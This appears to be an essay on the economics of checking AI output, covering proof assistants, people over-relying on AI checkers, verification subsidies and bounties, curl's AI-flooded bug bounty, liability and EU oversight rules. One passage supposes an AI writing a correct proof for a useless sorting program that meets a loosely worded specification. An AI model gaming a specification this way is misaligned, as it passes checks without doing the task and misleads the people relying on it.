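Checking takes almost no effort and is exact when fixed rules determine whether an answer is right. For example, a proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The proof has to be written in a formal language, but it doesn't matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds. Because the program only applies rules, there is no reason to expect it to share an AI's blind spots. Cunningham lists the soundness of a formal proof as taking little effort to verify and that of an ordinary human-written proof as taking a lot. Catalini and colleagues also give proofs as an example of "easy verification", where people can safely use a result without understanding how the AI found it.

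People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they intended. Suppose an AI is asked to write a program that sorts a list and to prove that it works. If the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, the AI could give a correct proof for a useless program that always returns an empty list. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In mathematics, a slightly too broad definition, or assumptions that can't all be true, can likewise make a hard problem trivial.

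Checking the statement's meaning can take much less time than reading the proof, because a statement of a few lines may have a proof of thousands. The check doesn't take longer when the AI writes a longer proof, and one careful reading is enough for every later attempt to prove the same statement. But it may require an expert, especially if the statement relies on unfamiliar definitions. Asking the AI that wrote the statement to confirm its meaning risks correlated errors again, because an AI that misunderstood the problem may misread the statement in the same way.

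Most work has no such statement. A computer can confirm that a figure in a legal memo matches its source, but no fixed rule determines whether the memo gives good advice.

### Do people check less when an AI has already checked?

If an AI checker removes most errors, people have less reason to look for the rest. Checking less can be a sensible use of their time if they know how good the checker is, but otherwise it can be free-riding that lets more errors through. Suppose the first AI errs in 5 percent of drafts, and a person who bears all the damage from errors reads the drafts as in the earlier search model, where checking isn't worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85 percent. The table assumes that the errors left by the AI checker are no harder for a person to find.

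| Share of errors the AI checker catches | Share the person thinks it catches | Minutes the person reads | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI checker | – | 8.9 | 0.85% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 6.3 | 0.85% |
| 40% | 90% | 0 | 3% |

With the good checker, the person stops reading and fewer errors get through. A person who knows the weak checker's limits saves some time and lets through as many errors as they would without an AI checker. But a person who overrates it lets through three and a half times as many.

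Evidence on how people respond to AI checkers is indirect. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 percent of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards broader concerns, such as a program's design, and 14 percent disagreed. Some interviewees trusted AI to fix smaller faults first. This division of labour uses the strengths of each. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), over 95 percent of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also commented on testing and helped others understand the code. However, people may then not check for small faults that the AI misses.

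*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects now write about half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024. Comments fell for code written both with and without AI. Reviewers may be leaving the work to AI checkers, or they may have more code to read. Neither the survey nor the comment counts show whether people read less carefully because an AI has already checked the work, but the radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions show that this could happen.

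A team can test whether it is overrating its AI checker by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the drafts the AI has passed or corrected. In 200 such drafts, they would expect to find one error if the AI catches 90 percent of errors and six if it catches 40 percent.

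## Who should pay for verification, and would subsidies work?

Someone who does all the checking but bears only a tenth of the damage will usually check too little. Suppose a worker passes AI drafts on to a client, and 2 percent of the drafts contain an error. A full check always finds the error and takes five minutes of the worker's time, valued at $1 a minute. An uncaught error does $600 of damage, of which the worker bears $60. Checking a draft costs the worker $5 and saves them $1.20 on average, so they skip it. The check would have saved the worker and client a combined $12 on average, so skipping it leaves the two of them $7 worse off per draft.

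The client could pay the worker to check. That works if the client can see whether the worker has checked, and if errors harm only that client rather than thousands of people who never deal with the worker. Otherwise a government, an employer or a charity may have to intervene.

### What each remedy changes

A subsidy pays for part of each check, which lowers the checking cost, k. Liability raises the checker's share of the damage, D. A bounty pays for each error found, a mandate fixes the amount of checking, and public tools and data lower k for everyone. The table shows how strong each remedy must be for the worker in the example to check every draft.

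| Remedy | If the AI errs in 2% of drafts | If it errs in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for each check | over $3.80 | over $4.40 |
| Liability | worker bears over 42% of the damage | over 83% |
| Bounty for each error found | over $190 | over $440 |
| Public tools | a check costs under $1.20 | under $0.60 |
| Mandate | a rule that the worker obeys | the same rule |

When the error rate falls below 0.83 percent, a check costs more than it saves the worker and client together, so checking should stop. A worker who bears all the damage, or who receives a $540 bounty for each error found, will stop at that point. The bounty equals the client's share of the damage. But a mandate, or a subsidy that covers the full $5 cost of a check, keeps the worker checking however low the error rate falls. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, each check costs $5 and prevents an average of 60 cents of damage.

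The remedies also require different evidence. A sponsor who pays for checks needs to know that they took place, while one who pays a bounty for errors only needs to see the error. Liability works only if the person harmed can trace the damage to the checker.

Policies aimed at AI providers aren't interchangeable either. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) show this in *AI as a Credence Good* with a model of two competing providers. Suppose a more reliable AI saves each user $10 in errors, but its slower speed costs them $3. If only a fifth of users understand a certificate of its reliability, users value that reliability at $2 on average, less than the delay costs them. Certification helps by raising the share of users who understand. A minimum standard removes the less reliable AI from the market, even for people whose work doesn't need the better one. Liability makes the less reliable AI more expensive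 to sell, whether or not users understand the difference.

### Can owners buy too much verification?

Pinter argues that firms do not always check too little. When all firms in the model spend more on verification, such as hidden tests of their AI agents' work, wages rise. Each owner assumes wages will stay the same when deciding how much to spend, and so gains less than expected. If that were the only effect, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

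Risks that firms share can reverse this result. If misbehaving agents can bring down software that many firms use, one firm's verification also protects the others. This benefit outweighs the effect on wages only if the shared risk is large enough, and nobody has measured that risk. Pinter asked AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a shared loss in a year, but two of their 36 alternative scenarios implied chances of about 68 and 83 percent.

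The argument is therefore a reason to be careful with a general subsidy for verification. It is weaker where an error harms an identifiable client and wages hardly matter. Funding a subsidy through a charge on AI capacity would come close to the shift in spending, from capacity to verification, that does raise welfare in the model.

### Paying for errors or paying for time

A bounty pays less per hour as errors become rarer. Suppose an outside auditor checks 12 drafts an hour and can earn either $600 for each error found or $5 for each draft checked.

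| AI error rate | Hourly pay from the bounty | Hourly pay per draft | Cost of each error found when paying per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $720 | $60 | $50 |
| 1% | $72 | $60 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $7.20 | $60 | $5,000 |

An auditor who could earn $60 an hour elsewhere would stop working for the bounty when the error rate fell below 0.83 percent. If an error does $600 of damage, that is the right point to stop looking for errors one by one. But most bounties are much smaller than the damage, so auditors stop too early.

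Bounties are also a poor way to find out how reliable an AI is, because auditors earn nothing for clean drafts, even though the sponsor learns something valuable from them. If the true error rate is 0.1 percent, an auditor paid $600 per error would earn about $1.55 an hour for the 352 thorough audits in Lijo's example.

Payment per audit has the opposite weakness, because an auditor who skims each draft earns more per hour than one who reads it. A sponsor can combine the two kinds of payment, as the ERROR programme does to find mistakes in published research. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper they check and a bonus for any errors, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious. They check code, statistical analyses and references in highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, according to Dementia Researcher's *cash for catching scientific errors*. The University of Bern funds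 the programme, which has 250,000 francs over four years, according to Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*.

ERROR has been slow. According to *The ERROR project*, a post on a statistics blog, it planned about 100 reviews but had published four by mid-2025, more than a year after it began. One of the four found a major error that affected the paper's main conclusion. The post adds that authors have to agree to a review. They receive a bonus even when reviewers find minor errors, which gives them a reason to agree, but those who expect trouble can still refuse. The programme therefore can't show how common errors are in influential papers, and four reviews would be too few to estimate the rate even if nobody could refuse.

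The budget comes to 2,500 francs per planned paper, including administration. That is not much for work that may take an expert several days, so the programme probably relies partly on reviewers who care about the result.

### What AI did to bug bounties

Many software companies and projects pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free data transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes its experience in *The pressure* and related posts on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl's bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of at least $1,150 each. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by several software companies.

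AI then made convincing reports almost effortless to write. In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports to curl described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. Curl's maintainers therefore had to read at least 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, instead of six or seven.

The bounty had created the problem it was meant to solve. People who submitted AI-written reports without checking them could win a reward and lost little if they were wrong, while the maintainers did the checking. Suppose a report takes a dollar's worth of time to generate and has a 1 percent chance of earning $1,000. The sender gains $9 on average. If maintainers spend two hours checking each report, with their time valued at a dollar a minute, they use $12,000 worth of time for every $1,000 reward.

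A fee of more than $9 per report would stop this sender. Stenberg considered a fee but rejected it, because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away. The project ended its rewards on 31 January 2026 instead.

The quality of reports then recovered. By April, the share that described real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 or 16 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, though the number of reports had doubled again. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. It isn't clear how much ending the rewards contributed, because AI models also improved. HackerOne, the platform that ran the bounty, had found that reports to other open-source projects with bounties stayed mostly flat while curl's surged, so rewards alone can't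 explain the increase at curl.

People have kept looking for flaws in curl without a bounty. The project has confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, almost as many as in the nearly seven years it paid for them (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). AI has made flaws so much easier to find that other motives, such as reputation, now seem to be enough.

The scarce resource is now the time of people who can judge the reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week October 24, 2026* that about ten new reports arrived each day for several days in October. He put the work at hours to days per issue in his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would occupy more than two people full time.

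From 26 October, curl asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the total work and gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw. The policy may also create a volunteer's dilemma, in which each outsider waits for someone else to do the checking.

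Other schemes have stopped paying too. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused new submissions in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that about 80 percent of its payouts were for finding flaws and 20 percent for helping to fix them, and that HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between finding and fixing. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, paused its own bounties as a result, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Bounty companies have responded with stricter vetting and AI filters, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

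The computer scientist Donald Knuth has paid readers $2.56 for each error they find in his books. He has temporarily stopped accepting error reports because AI produces them faster than he can check them, according to Newsroom America (2026).

### Paying auditors and sharing what they find

Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund independent auditors, including academics, to continuously test widely used AI systems and publish what they find. They call this a "white hat" subsidy, after the term for hackers who look for flaws to fix them. They also propose public records of failures, in formats that organisations can combine. A firm that keeps such records to itself gains an advantage over its competitors, who have to discover the same errors themselves.

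Suppose ten firms use the same AI, an undiscovered flaw would cost each of them $20,000, and finding it costs $50,000. No single firm would pay for the search, even though it would prevent $200,000 in total losses. A public auditor could search once for all of them.

Experience at curl suggests that such a subsidy should also pay for dealing with the findings. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs, and the suggested fix for the fourth would have created the weakness it warned about. The scan was useful, since 41 of the 45 findings were real problems. But most fixes still required human work, and 11 of the bugs remained open about two weeks later. Stenberg may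 reconsider taking part because most of the findings were trivial.

Paying an expert can spare maintainers some of this work if the expert also sorts the findings. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week June 12, 2026* that a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week in June on curl as part of a collaboration with OpenAI. The engineer produced 22 issues, one of which the curl project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

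AI companies' support for software security has gone mostly to finding flaws. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it committed up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos Preview model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits make it cheaper to search for flaws and draft repairs, but they don't pay maintainers' wages. Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency does pay developers to maintain open-source software. Stenberg wants more companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can hire more people. Each company can leave this to the others, which is the usual argument for public funding.

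Public tools could eventually make some of these payments unnecessary. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) created an open benchmark that measures how well AI checkers find errors in public policy research, and at what price. The best models missed more than two-thirds of errors in early 2025 but only 1 percent by July 2026. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. If the $5 check in the opening example became that much cheaper and caught half of all errors, a worker who bore only a tenth of the damage would use it whenever more than 0.19 percent of the AI's drafts contained an error.

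That calculation leaves out the time people spend on false alarms, which caused most of the trouble for curl's maintainers. A benchmark helps if it also reports how often a checker's warnings are right, because then each buyer doesn't have to test that separately.

### Who should be liable?

Liability gives people a reason to prevent errors without public spending, but its effect depends on who is liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to verify an AI's advice. The AI's developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, and the expert can't observe that investment. If the expert is liable for harm to patients, the expert has the right incentive to verify, but the developer has no reason to make the AI more accurate. If the developer is liable, it invests more and the expert verifies less.

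De Chiara and colleagues conclude that experts should be liable only when liability makes them check and their checks are critical. Once the AI is accurate enough to use without checks, it is better to make the developer liable. However, a moderate improvement in the AI may stop experts from checking while their checks are still worthwhile. The law can also exempt experts from liability if they checked the AI's advice, but the court then needs evidence that they did.

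European law is moving towards developer liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and it covers software, including AI. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving fault, but they still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property and data, but not a business's purely financial losses, so the client in the opening example would have to rely on a contract or on other laws. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal that, as De Chiara and colleagues explain, would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage.

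Liability does little to deter a firm that couldn't pay for the damage it might cause. If a firm owns $1 million and its AI agents could do $10 million of damage, it can lose only $1 million, so it has the same incentives as the worker in the opening example. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose requiring firms that run highly autonomous AI agents to buy insurance or to hold capital in proportion to the risk.

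Insurance can also make people less careful. If an insurer pays for all the damage and charges everyone the same premium, checking no longer saves the worker anything. Workers have a financial reason to check only if doing so lowers their premium or they pay part of each loss. Either way, insurers need to know how often AI systems fail and what firms do about it. Catalini and colleagues propose that regulators require standard incident reports and records of what AI agents did, so that insurers can set prices. They accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, which could affect many firms at once.

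### Do mandates buy attention or signatures?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

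Article 14 does not specify how long an overseer should spend checking or what share of errors they should catch. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, it does require in most cases that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though each may still rely on the other to check properly.

No one yet knows how these rules will work, but people have sometimes complied with other requirements only formally. Before curl ended its bounty, it made people declare whether they had used AI to write a report. According to LWN, a Linux news site, that worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers showed a similar weakness in coding agents' requests for permission.

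If a rule required the worker in the opening example to sign every draft, signing without reading would save the worker an average of $3.80 per draft when the AI errs 2 percent of the time. An inspector who rechecked 5 percent of signed drafts would catch only one in 1,000 of the unread drafts, because 98 percent of them are correct. The fine for a missed error would have to exceed $3,800 to make reading worthwhile. If the AI's error rate halved, the fine would have to exceed $8,800, so a better AI makes a mandate harder to enforce.

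Planted errors, which an employer can use to award bonuses, would also make enforcement easier. If 1 percent of drafts contained a planted error, a fine of $380 would be enough at an error rate of 2 percent, and $440 would be enough at an error rate of 1 percent. A rule can also require work that is hard to produce without checking. For example, radiologists could be required to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that they have to at least examine the image instead of confirming the AI's diagnosis with a click.
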